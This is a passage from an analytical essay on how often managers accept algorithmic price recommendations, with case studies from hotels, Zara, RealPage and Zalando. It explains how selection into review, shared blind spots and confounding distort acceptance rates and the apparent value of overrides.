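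Overriding a price also takes time. At the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, a manager could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set her own prices she had to open another screen and type in each one. In their model, the manager weighs this effort against a loss that grows with the square of the price error, so she may sensibly leave a small error alone. They found that managers rarely made small price changes, as one would expect if changing a price takes effort.

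Suppose checking and correcting the price of the coat takes $10 of the shop manager's time. She should let a 2 percent error pass, because it costs only about $6, but fix a 5 percent error, which costs about $38. The break-even point is an error of about 2.6 percent.

The reviewer's detection rate then depends on what counts as an error. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are off by 2 percent and 30 are off by 10 percent, and she corrects only 27 of the large errors, her acceptance rate is 97.3 percent. Her detection rate is 12 percent (27 of 230) if every deviation counts as an error, but 90 percent (27 of 30) if only the large errors are considered worth correcting. Anyone who reports a detection rate should therefore say how large an error had to be to count, and what it would have cost.

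Pricing errors that are too small to correct one at a time can still be expensive together. If the software prices every product in a chain 5 percent too low, correcting any one price may not be worth a manager's time, but the chain loses almost 1 percent of its profit. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by charging nearly the same prices in all its stores, although demand differs between them. That loss comes from a human habit rather than a software fault, but it shows how much a chain can lose through pricing that looks unremarkable in any one store. A firm is more likely to find such a loss by testing the model as a whole than by asking managers to inspect each price.

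### When the model and the reviewer share a blind spot

People often treat an accepted recommendation as two opinions in favour of the same price, which is reasonable if the manager and the model can go wrong for different reasons. But if they rely on the same information, they can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors the careful manager faces come from a booking feed that counts cancelled reservations as sales. Her own screen uses the same feed, so these recommendations look fine to her and she catches none of them. She still catches 80 percent of the other 25 and still overrides 19 sound recommendations. Her overrides fall from 59 to 39, and the errors she accepts rise from 10 to 30. The shared feed therefore raises her acceptance rate from 94.1 to 96.1 percent.

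In medicine, Lewis and Torgerson warn against treating two tests as independent evidence when they rest on similar biology. If one test misses an infected animal, the other is more likely to miss it too. Similarly, if a second reviewer, such as a regional manager, looks at the same screen and applies the same rule of thumb as the first, her approval adds little evidence, even if she is conscientious.

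Blind spots can also pass from the person to the model. The hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study regularly exchanged information about local demand with the company that supplied the recommendations. This probably improved the prices, but it makes agreement less informative. If a manager wrongly tells the company that a festival will fill the town, and the recommended price rises as a result, she will find the new price sensible and accept it because it is based on her own mistake.

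After a few years of high acceptance, the manager's sense of a normal price may come from the model. She may judge today's rent by comparing it with recent rents in the building, most of which the software recommended. That comparison would reveal a sudden cut of 30 percent, but not an upward drift of half a percent a month.

### Why a low rate is no clearer

Frequent overrides don't prove careful review, because a low acceptance rate could come from catching many errors or from rejecting many sound recommendations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses the usual terms, over-reliance for accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance for rejecting a correct one.

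For example, a skilled manager would accept about 60 percent of recommendations if 45 percent were wrong and he overrode 85 percent of those and 3 percent of the sound ones. A manager who overrode 40 percent of recommendations at random would also accept about 60 percent. If 5 percent of the recommendations he received were wrong, he would stop 20 errors and reject 380 sound prices per 1,000 recommendations.

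Zara is a real case of low acceptance. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that during the winter 2010 clearance sales, managers followed 61.0 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent in countries with franchises. Managers often cut a price that the software recommended leaving unchanged. Under their old rule, they cut prices both to clear stock and to bring two groups of products to the same price. Company rules then kept those groups together, so managers had fewer prices to decide in later weeks. A manager could therefore override a recommendation to save work, and could follow the old rule without finding any fault in the recommendation.

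The authors attribute only part of the low acceptance to such habits, and some overrides may have reflected the managers' knowledge of their markets. But the software had raised revenue in its pilot, so there is little reason to assume that around half of its recommendations deserved rejection. RealPage's figure of 40 to 50 percent weakens the claim that landlords followed the software almost automatically, but it isn't evidence that they were good at recognising bad recommendations either.

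A low acceptance rate, like a high one, is more useful when there is independent evidence about the model. If tests show that only 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, then about 50 in every 1,000 are wrong. A manager who accepts 60 percent overrides 400 of those 1,000, so at least 350 of her overrides were mistakes.

Evidence about whether the decisions were right can also help. The spare parts managers described in FM magazine overrode about 48 percent of recommendations and made the right decision 53 percent of the time. If 200 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the managers must have caught 105 of those errors and overridden 375 of the 800 sound recommendations to reach 530 right decisions with 480 overrides. That is a detection rate of about 53 percent and a false override rate of about 47 percent. If 500 recommendations had been wrong, the rates would be 51 and 45 percent.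 In both cases, the managers were only slightly more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a sound one.

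## What makes people accept recommendations without checking them?

Checking a price takes time, and a manager may have more pressing work. The hotel study by Garcia and colleagues has the best data on how this affects pricing, because it includes the days when managers did nothing as well as the days when they changed a price.

The data came from a European company that sells price recommendations to hundreds of independent hotels. They cover nine of these hotels for about 14 months and include about 60,000 bookings and almost 6 million daily observations, each giving the recommended and actual price of a room for one arrival date. The hotels are family-run and have around 50 rooms each, so pricing takes up only a small part of a manager's week.

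### How seldom the hotel managers looked

Recommended prices changed about once a week, but managers changed actual prices only about every 35 days, or about once for every five recommended changes. Even with a copying rate of 84 percent when they did change a price, they copied only about one recommended change in six.

The 84 percent comes from a sample that Garcia and colleagues restricted to cases where the price initially matched the recommendation, so that any later gap would reflect a new decision and not an old disagreement. The restriction also over-represents rooms and dates on which the manager had recently agreed with the software. In the full data, the copying rate is much lower and varies more between hotels.

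| | Restricted sample | Full sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily observations | 2.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Price changes that copied the recommendation exactly | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| The same, after the recommendation had moved by at least 10% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Lowest and highest copying rate at any hotel | 76% and 89% | 50% and 93% |

The timing of price changes suggests that managers made them when they had time. At one of the two largest hotels, the manager made almost half of her price changes on Tuesdays and Saturdays and very few on Thursdays and Sundays. The recommendations did not follow this weekly pattern.

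Copying also let managers change more prices. On days when they copied the recommendations for at least a full week of arrival dates, they changed about 118 prices on average, compared with 73 on other days when they changed prices. On some days a manager accepted hundreds of recommendations without setting any prices herself. She can't have considered each of those prices carefully, though she may have looked through the list for odd ones.

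### Why managers copied the largest changes most often

The hotel managers responded more to drastic recommendations, although standard economic models of advice predict that extreme advice has less influence. When the recommendation had not moved since their last price change, they changed the price on fewer than 1 percent of days. When it had moved by more than 10 percent, they changed the price on more than 11 percent of days and were also more likely to copy the recommendation exactly.

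Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which the manager faces two costs:

1. She sees the current price, the recommended price and how busy she is. She can leave the price alone at no cost.
2. If she pays an attention cost, something relevant comes to mind, such as the chef's absence. She can then copy the recommended price.
3. If she also pays a thinking cost, she works out what else she knows and can set any price she likes.

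The model writes the best price change as x + y + z. The algorithm knows x, the manager learns y by paying attention, and she learns z by thinking further. Her loss grows with the square of the pricing error. After learning y, she copies the recommended change r if

(r − x̂ − y)² + σ² < c

where x̂ is her estimate of x after seeing the recommendation, σ² is the variance of z, and c is the thinking cost. The left side is the loss she expects from copying. In the estimates for all nine hotels together, thinking costs about ten times as much as paying attention, and both costs rise when she is busy.

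When a recommendation changes only slightly, a manager looks at it only if she has time, and then she often has time to set her own price too. A large change is worth looking at even on a busy day, when she may only have time to copy the recommended price.

Suppose the recommended price changes by 3 percent on 50 occasions, and the manager is busy on 40 of them. She looks at the recommendation only on the 10 quiet occasions, when she copies six prices and sets four herself, so she copies 60 percent of the recommendations she looks at. If the price changes by 12 percent instead, she also looks on 30 of the busy occasions and copies the price each time. Her copying rate rises to 90 percent (36 of 40), although she trusts the software no more than before.

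Another possible explanation is that managers trust large changes more because they assume the software has strong evidence for them, which could be a good reason to copy. If so, managers who set their own prices should also follow large recommendations more closely than small ones. Garcia and colleagues found no sign of this, since the relationship between recommended and manual changes was close to a straight line. The comparison isn't perfect, because managers chose which prices to set themselves, but it counts against extra trust as the main explanation.

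In this model, the manager checks the price, but not very thoroughly. What comes to mind in the second step could still stop her from copying it, so copying isn't rubber-stamping in the strict sense.

### Recommendations that overshoot

When managers set their own prices, they changed them by only 0.72 percent for each 1 percent the software recommended, or 0.54 percent in the full data. This is partly because setting a price takes effort, so managers mostly do it when they know something that contradicts the recommendation. After accounting for this, the model gives an estimated exaggeration factor of 1.2, meaning that the software recommends a 6 percent rise when its own information supports 5 percent. If managers were only correcting for exaggeration, the 0.72 figure would imply a factor of 1.39.

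The company has a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends, because a larger change is more likely to make the manager act. It wants her to update prices more often than she would choose to, since it advertises the extra revenue its customers earn and she is the one who spends time on the updates. But if she copies the recommended price, the price she sets will be exaggerated too.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers had no access to the algorithm. They inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour, assuming that managers know how much the software exaggerates and that the company chooses the amount that serves it best. Managers who dislike large price changes might also move prices only part of the way to the recommendation.

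The data show that managers' prices and the software's recommendations often continued to differ. After a manager set a price that differed from the recommendation, the software immediately revised its recommendation in 83 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those revisions matched her price.

### What full delegation would have changed

In the simulation, full delegation to the algorithm cut the expected loss from mispricing by 4 to 36 percent. The managers cut it by 1 to 2 percent, or up to about 3 percent if their time is not counted. If prices never change, the expected loss is the combined variance of x, y and z. An algorithm in full control accounts for x but not y or z, so it reduces the loss by x's share of the total, which was 4 percent at one hotel and 36 percent at another. Even at the second hotel, almost two-thirds of the loss would remain, because avoiding it takes information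 that only the manager can supply. But the managers used so little of this information that the algorithm would have done better alone.

Several assumptions behind this result favour delegation:

- The algorithm's information is always sound, so the simulation leaves out broken data feeds and penny prices.
- The best price is inferred from how managers and the company behave, not from the profits that different prices earned.
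- The algorithm stops exaggerating once it controls prices. This matters little, since with the exaggeration the reduction would still be about 4 to 33 percent.
- The algorithm knows as much as before, although some of its information on local demand comes from managers, who might stop supplying it.

However, keeping managers in charge works better than delegation in a version of the model where they more often have time to set prices themselves and have enough information of their own.

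If the estimates are roughly right, the managers lost money because they seldom reviewed their prices, not because they accepted recommendations too often. The long gaps between price changes are evidence of this inattention. Copying the recommendations could still have been justified, since in the model even an exaggerated recommendation is usually better than an old price.

### Too many prices to set

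At Zara, managers had to set prices every week during clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca counted more than 200 price categories (sets of products that share a price) at the start of the winter 2010 sales. Managers of countries where Zara owns the stores all worked at its headquarters in Spain and had to use the software that recommended prices, but they could override it. Franchise managers worked for separate companies and could ignore the software.

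| Winter 2010 clearance sales | Zara-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers of Zara-owned stores and franchise managers responded to extra work in opposite ways. For each additional price category in a product group, such as women's basic shirts, managers of Zara-owned stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, often by merging categories to save work. Franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to depart from it, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. They seem to have left more of the difficult decisions to the software.

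Overload can therefore lower an acceptance rate as well as raise it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers at headquarters, who worked alongside their peers, may have felt they had to prove their worth when the task became harder. This is a guess, since the data don't include their motives.

The franchise managers' response looks like inattention, because having more prices to set doesn't make any single recommendation more accurate. But it could also be sensible, because the number of possible price combinations grows quickly with the number of categories, so the software may have its greatest advantage over a person when there are many categories. We can't tell which explanation is right from the data, because they don't include the prices managers would have set on their own.

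### What the screen shows

Zara also changed the software's display to make managers think about revenue. The original screen, modelled on the old weekly reports, emphasised stock and the speed of sales. In summer 2011 Zara added a measure of clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's value at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure on this measure for the same week of the previous year, and the franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara-owned stores.

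Zara made both changes for everyone at once, so the comparison group also saw the new screens, which it had helped to design. The acceptance rate rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by about 5 among those who had followed it most. Part of that contrast may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to be less extreme the next time, but this would not explain the average rise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the display changes preliminary.

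Revenue, as measured by the figure on the screen, also improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013. But a before-and-after comparison over three years can't show how much of the improvement came from the display changes.

Zara raised acceptance by changing what managers saw, without improving the recommendations. This doesn't mean managers checked less. The comparison with last year may have shown them that following the software led to better results, which would be a good reason to rely on it. Or it may just have drawn their attention away from unsold stock.

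A screen can also make agreement the easiest option. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Its interface shows the system's assessment with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, so officials never record their own judgment first. They agree with the system 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its positive predictions prove correct.

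These two figures may describe mostly different cases. If the system rates most prisoners as low risk, officials could agree with nearly all of its assessments while rejecting many of its positive predictions. The figures are a reason to examine the positive predictions separately, but they don't prove that officials approve everything.

Adding information to the screen may not help people find errors either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI advice that was correct in 75 percent of cases. The simplest screen showed only the overall advice, while the most detailed one also showed separate advice for each type of input data, with explanations.

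| | Simplest screen | Richest screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed advice overall | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The richest screen made participants accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice, but it did not make them better at telling the two apart. Their results improved because most of the advice was correct. If more than about 53 percent of it had been wrong, and participants had still accepted each kind at the same rates, the richest screen would have made their results worse.

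### People who intervene in the wrong places

Some people engage with recommendations but still don't correct the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 students, participants saw a profile with nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject and family background, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

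The experimenters randomly assigned 184 participants to a group that could adjust the recommendations, while the others had to accept them. The recommended number was already filled in, so accepting it took no effort, but participants who could change it did so 63 percent of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't make changes.

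Participants were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst recommendations. They adjusted 60 percent of those in the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of the rest. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. If only the large errors count as wrong and any adjustment counts as an override, the detection rate was 60 percent and the false override rate was 64 percent, so participants did about as well as someone adjusting recommendations at random.

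Participants rejected most of what they saw, so this is not evidence of widespread rubber-stamping. It is also unclear whether they were inattentive, because they had little to help them recognise a large error. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned how accurate their own predictions were. A hotel manager whose screen shows only the data the model has already used may be in much the same position, while one who also knows that her chef is away is better able to spot an error.

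Participants were about as likely to adjust a recommendation from the model as one from another person, but when they did, they changed the model's less. The two recommendations for each student were nearly identical, so participants made smaller changes because they deferred more to the model, not because its advice was better.

Expertise may partly protect people from accepting wrong recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on questions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the online participants 76 percent. A control group that received no suggestions did better on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions caused some of these errors.

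### Whether anything depends on being right

Paying people to be accurate should help if they accept bad advice because they aren't trying, but it should change little if they can't tell that the advice is bad. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice rarely did, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people who had no AI, but got fewer right.

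Participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often when they were rewarded for accuracy. The reward gave them no new information about the answers, so some of their earlier acceptance probably came from a lack of effort. Because the advice was also mostly bad, this finding is among the clearest evidence of inattention discussed here.

Incentives don't remove the effort of checking, though. Zara's managers earned more when their sales brought in more revenue, and the hotels were family businesses, so both groups already had money at stake. The hotel managers still left most prices alone for weeks.

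People may also defer much less when the recommendation is only one part of a larger file. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants.

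Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to be admitted, so the officers' decisions broadly agreed with the models. But when the models disagreed about an applicant, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The agreement seems to have come mainly from the models giving higher scores to the kinds of applications officers would have favored anyway. The experiment can't rule out a modest influence, since the data would also fit an effect of about 1 percentage point, compared with an overall admission rate of only 5.4 percent.

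The officers read essays and recommendation letters and had no button for accepting a score, so their task was very different from approving a list of prices. The experiment also didn't measure which decisions were correct, so it can't show whether the officers would catch a bad score.

A study of child welfare hotlines, which Lee and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing this. Hotline workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score they saw misestimated the risk to the child, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence that they were checking, because people who approved every recommendation without looking would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones.

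## How does the choice of cases for review change the rate?

The admissions officers saw every application with its score, but pricing managers often see only some of the software's recommendations. The others take effect or expire without anyone looking at them. This selection into review can change the acceptance rate even if the software and the manager stay the same.

### What keeps a recommendation from reaching a person

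Automatic acceptance has the most obvious effect, because the manager sees only the changes that exceed the limits. A list of exceptions also limits what she sees, for example to products whose sales are far from the forecast.

Software can also hold back a drastic recommendation before anyone sees it. The Justice Department's proposed settlement would require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases. A manager who dislikes deep cuts will reject fewer recommendations if the software rarely recommends them.

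A manager who approves prices in bulk may never look at some of the recommendations on her screen. If she approves 100 prices with one click, a log can show 100 acceptances by a person, even if she read only the first ten.

When software sets prices by default, managers choose which prices to review. Category managers at Zalando pick products they think they can price better. Huelden and colleagues report that human interventions there made up about 7 percent of daily prices but 15 percent of revenue. Managers' choices may also depend on which products stand out. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports lab experiments in which participants focused on the expensive products when they could adjust a list of prices.

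Managers may leave a recommendation unchanged because they never reviewed it. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, studied software that predicts how many rooms a hotel will fill. Managers can override this forecast before the software uses it to recommend prices. Her data from 1,752 hotels include 20.1 million forecasts and 228,649 manual adjustments, or roughly one adjustment for every 88 forecasts. Counting every unadjusted forecast as accepted would give an acceptance rate of almost 99 percent, but the totals don't show how many of those forecasts anyone looked at. The same night can also count several times, because the forecasts cover seven time horizons (Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz, 2023, *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*).

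Finally, clients who distrust the software may stop using it. Suppose a vendor has ten clients of equal size, of which eight follow 90 percent of its recommendations and two follow 30 percent. The average is 78 percent. If the two sceptical clients cancel, it rises to 90 percent, even though the other eight behave as before. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80 percent of an inventory tool's recommendations after a year. If a company like that stops using its software, the vendor's average no longer includes it.

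The hotel figures may have this problem too, because Garcia and colleagues studied nine hotels chosen partly for their long experience with the pricing system. Hotels that tried the system and stopped using it might have copied fewer of its prices. But users who keep a pricing system don't always follow it. In the experimental pricing game of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), most participants kept using the algorithm but frequently overrode its recommendations, more often with a lower price than a higher one.

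### One set of decisions, two rates

Suppose a retailer's software makes 10,000 recommendations in a month. Of these, 9,000 fall within the limits for automatic acceptance and take effect without review. The other 1,000 go to a manager, who accepts 600 and overrides 400. The overall acceptance rate is 96 percent (9,600 of 10,000), but the rate among reviewed cases is 60 percent.

If s is the share of recommendations that reach the manager and R is the share of those that she accepts, the overall rate is:

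A = (1 − s) + sR

In this example, the overall acceptance rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96 percent. If the manager had rejected every recommendation she saw, the rate would still have been 90 percent, which is near the top of RealPage's published range.

Now suppose the retailer widens the limits, so that another 500 recommendations take effect automatically. The manager would have accepted 350 of these and overridden 150. She makes the same decisions as before on the remaining 500, accepting 250.

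| Limits | Take effect unseen | Reach the manager | She accepts | Overall rate | Rate among reviewed cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 9,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 96% | 60% |
| Wider | 9,500 | 500 | 250 | 97.5% | 50% |
| Everything automatic | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | None |

The overall rate rises because 150 prices that the manager would have changed now take effect. She would still make the same decision about every price, but a vendor might present the increase as growing trust in its software.

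The reviewed rate falls in this example because the manager now sees only large changes, which she doubts more than small ones. It could rise in other settings. The hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study copied the largest recommended changes most often, so wider limits there might have raised both rates.

The reviewed rate also depends on what counts as a review. Suppose that under the original limits, the manager approved 500 of the 1,000 recommendations with a single click. She examined the other 500 one by one and accepted 100 of them. Her acceptance rate is 60 percent if every recommendation that reached her screen counts as reviewed, but 20 percent if only the ones she examined count.

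Even then, the rate is an average over different kinds of cases. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) points out that people are not equally likely to accept every recommendation, and that this can produce unequal results for different groups even if the algorithm is unbiased. The manager might, for example, accept price increases more often than cuts. If the 1,000 reviewed recommendations were half increases and half cuts, and she accepted 400 of the increases but only 200 of the cuts, her rate would still be 60 percent. Customers would pay more than if she had rejected both kinds equally often.

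### When only the doubtful cases get a review

A low acceptance rate among reviewed cases can make good software look bad. Suppose the retailer's software is good at identifying which of its recommendations are doubtful, and sends only those to the manager. She reviews 1,000, of which 400 are wrong, and overrides only those 400, so her acceptance rate is 60 percent. The other 9,000 take effect without review, and 1 percent of them, or 90, are wrong. The software is therefore wrong in 490 of 10,000 cases, or 4.9 percent, but someone who knew only the acceptance rate might think it was wrong 40 percent of the time.

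The same two rates also fit a much worse model. If 10 percent of the unseen recommendations are wrong, the software makes 1,300 errors in total, an error rate of 13 percent. The manager's record is unchanged, and she still catches every error that reaches her, but she now stops only 31 percent of all errors (400 of 1,300), compared with 82 percent in the first case (400 of 490).

The overall detection rate is therefore the share of errors that reach the manager multiplied by the share of those that she catches. A firm can raise this rate by training her or by sending her more of the cases that contain errors. Training would not raise it here, because she already catches every error she sees.

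Limits based on the size of a price change miss some errors. A recommendation to leave the price alone is always within the limits, so the manager will never see one that fails to raise room prices for a festival. She also won't see a series of small changes that gradually moves the price too far, because each change is within the limits.

A reader therefore needs to know both acceptance rates, what share of the recommendations a person reviewed, and approximately how many of the unreviewed ones were wrong. The rates and the share reviewed can be calculated from a good price log, but someone has to check some of the prices that took effect without review to estimate the errors.

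### Why overrides can look worse than they were

*Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), a paper from the hotel industry, notes that an objective measure of the success of overrides is still largely undeveloped. Comparing what a hotel earned when the manager accepted the recommended price with what it earned when she overrode it can mislead, because she chose which prices to override and those cases may differ from the rest.

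Suppose a hotel manager overrides the recommended price on 100 weak nights and accepts it on 900 normal ones. On the weak nights, her prices earn €80 per room, while the recommended prices would have earned €70.

| | Nights | Earned per room | Would have earned at the recommended price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overridden, weak demand | 100 | €80 | €70 |
| Accepted, normal demand | 900 | €100 | €100 |

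The overridden nights earned €20 less than the accepted ones, so the overrides look like mistakes. In fact each one earned the hotel an extra €10 per room. The comparison combines this gain with the €30 by which the weak nights would have fallen short anyway:

€80 − €100 = (€80 − €70) + (€70 − €100)

The comparison is confounded because weak demand both prompts the override and lowers the earnings. A firm that concluded from it that overrides reduce earnings might forbid them and lose €10 per room on every weak night.

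The error can also make managers' overrides look better than they are. Suppose a fashion retailer's manager notices which products are becoming popular and discounts 100 of them against the software's recommendation. The discounted products earn €130 each in a week, while 900 products at the recommended price earn €100 each. The overrides appear to add €30 per product, but the discounted products would have earned €140 each at the recommended price, so each override cost the retailer €10.

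Zara's managers selected cases in this way when they overrode recommendations for slow-selling stock. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week a product would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3 percent increase in the probability of an override. When managers overrode a recommendation, each additional week was associated with a 10.8 percent larger gap between their price and the recommended one.

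Slow-selling products usually earn less whatever their price. Comparing Zara's overridden prices with its accepted ones would therefore probably make the overrides look bad, even if every one had been an improvement. The comparison would be just as unreliable if the overrides had been harmful, because it would mix the harm with the effect of slow sales.

The choice of cases can also distort conclusions about the software. In the model that Garcia and colleagues fitted to the hotel data, about half of the software's apparent exaggeration of price changes arises because managers choose which prices to set themselves.

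Comparing one kind of override with another doesn't avoid the problem. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that large manual adjustments to statistical forecasts improved accuracy more than small ones. One explanation is that people make large adjustments when they know something important, such as an upcoming promotion, and small ones out of habit. If so, a manager who doubled all her adjustments would make her forecasts worse, because she wouldn't know anything more.

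The accepted prices are a mixed group too. Some are prices the manager would have charged anyway, and others are prices she charged only because the software recommended them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the first kind "always aligned" and the second "yielding". It also divides overrides into "never aligned" decisions, where the manager would have rejected the recommended price either way, and "contrarian" ones, where she would have charged that price if she hadn't seen the recommendation. Finding out whether following the software improved a manager's prices would require comparing the result of each yielding decision with what her own price would have earned. A price log doesn't show which accepted prices were yielding decisions, and comparing accepted prices with overrides on other nights doesn't answer the question.

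### What controlling for demand can repair

An analyst can make the comparison fairer by using nights with similar demand. Suppose the manager overrides the recommended price when few guests have booked two weeks before arrival, but on some equally slow nights she was too busy to review it. If those nights earned €70 per room at the recommended price, the comparison gives the right answer, a gain of €10.

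The analyst must measure demand as it stood before the override. A lower price attracts more guests, so matching nights by their final number of bookings removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

Controlling for bookings doesn't fully correct the comparison if the manager has a reason that isn't in the data. Suppose she has heard from the organiser that a conference has moved to another town. Two weeks ahead, bookings look the same as they did for other nights when demand later picked up and the recommended price earned €90 per room. Compared with those nights, her overrides still look €10 worse, although they earned €10 more than the recommended price would have. Controlling for bookings has only reduced the error from €30 to €20.

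The analyst usually works with the same records as the model, so he also lacks the manager's private information. The better the model uses those records, the more a sensible manager's overrides will depend on information that isn't in them.

Other fields provide evidence that people act on such information. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* cites research on shops where managers improved on an automated ordering system by using information the system lacked. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection workers made better decisions about investigations when they had access to an algorithm's risk score. They used other information to decide whom to investigate, rather than concentrating on the children with the highest scores. Comparing only children with the same score would not have controlled for that information.

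Asking managers to record their reasons helps a little. RealPage's customers write notes when they decline a recommendation, and an analyst could use these to separate overrides made because of roadworks from those made out of habit. But managers don't write a reason when they accept, so the analyst can't find the nights needed for a fair comparison, when there were roadworks and the manager accepted the price anyway. Some of the notes may also give whatever reason will satisfy the pricing advisor.

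Delays in changing prices offer another partial solution. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, used these delays to estimate how hotel guests respond to prices. The recommendation reflects much of the algorithm's information about demand for a given night. If two nights have similar recommendations but different prices because the manager hasn't yet updated one of them, the price difference is largely unrelated to demand. They used a control function, a statistical term that stands in for the part of demand that would otherwise distort the estimate.

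With such an estimate, a hotel can calculate roughly what it would have earned at a price it didn't charge. The method requires price differences that arose because managers were slow. When a manager overrides a price because she has heard about the conference, the conference affects both the price and the number of guests, and the recommendation can't account for it.

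## What would have happened without the override?

An override is worth the profit at the manager's price minus the profit that the recommended price would have earned:

V = π(pₕ) − π(pᵣ)

Here π is profit, pₕ is the human price and pᵣ is the recommended price. A firm charges only one of these prices at a time, so it sees only one of the two profits.

Suppose a jacket costs a fashion retailer €50. The software recommends a price of €80, but the manager discounts the jacket to €60 and sells 60 of them in two weeks, for a profit of €600. If 15 customers would have paid €80, the recommended price would have earned €450, so the override added €150. If 25 customers would have paid it, the recommended price would have earned €750, so the override cost €150. The price log doesn't show how many customers would have paid €80, because the retailer never offered the jacket at that price.

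The answer also depends on whether the retailer wants more revenue or more profit. The discount brought in €3,600 of revenue, compared with €1,200 or €2,000 at the recommended price, so it raised revenue in both cases but profit in only one.

### Blocking overrides at random

A firm with many products can run an experiment to estimate the profit it would have earned without the overrides. Managers propose overrides as usual, and the firm randomly selects some to carry out. It blocks the rest, so the recommended price stays in effect for those products.

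Suppose the manager proposes 200 discounts and the retailer blocks 100 of them at random. The discounted products earn €600 each on average and the blocked ones earn €570, so, apart from luck, her overrides added an average of €30 each. This comparison is fair even if she knows something that isn't in any database, because a style that only she knows to be fading is as likely to be among the blocked products as among the discounted ones. Random blocking therefore removes the main flaw in raw comparisons of overridden and accepted prices.

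The result is still an average, so a gain of €30 could come from 200 modest improvements, or from a few excellent overrides and many that lost money.

Such an experiment can also mislead because similar products compete for the same customers. If the retailer discounts a blue jacket but blocks the discount on a similar green one, some people who would have bought the green jacket buy the blue one instead. The green jacket then sells less than it would have if both discounts had been blocked, which makes the overrides look better than they were. The retailer can reduce this problem by sorting close substitutes into groups and blocking either all the overrides in a group or none. The results are then less precise, because the retailer is randomizing a few thousand groups instead of a hundred thousand products. The retailer could instead show different prices to different customers, but most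 online retailers consider that unethical.

Effects on stock take longer to appear. A discount that sells 60 jackets instead of 20 leaves 40 fewer in the warehouse. A two-week experiment measures the small profit on those 40 jackets but not what they would have earned later. The discount was worse than it looks if they would have sold at €80 the following month, and better if the retailer would otherwise have cleared them at €30.

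Sales are also noisy, especially in fashion, where most products sell only a few units a week. Suppose two-week profit per product has a standard deviation of €50, and overrides add €2 on average. With 1,000 products in each group, the standard error of the difference is about €2.24, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000 in each group, it is about €0.71, small enough to distinguish €2 from zero.

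The firm can keep the experiment secret, but managers who watch their products closely will eventually notice that some of their overrides were not applied. They might then stop proposing overrides, or propose deeper discounts to make up for the missing ones, and the experiment would no longer test their normal behaviour.

The software can also react to an override. *Human in the loop dynamic pricing*, a research summary by the consultancy Charles River Associates, points out that overrides change the demand data from which an algorithm learns. A manager who tries €60 produces sales figures at a price the algorithm might never have chosen, so even an unprofitable override can improve later recommendations, a benefit that a two-week experiment does not measure.

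### Zalando's first experiment

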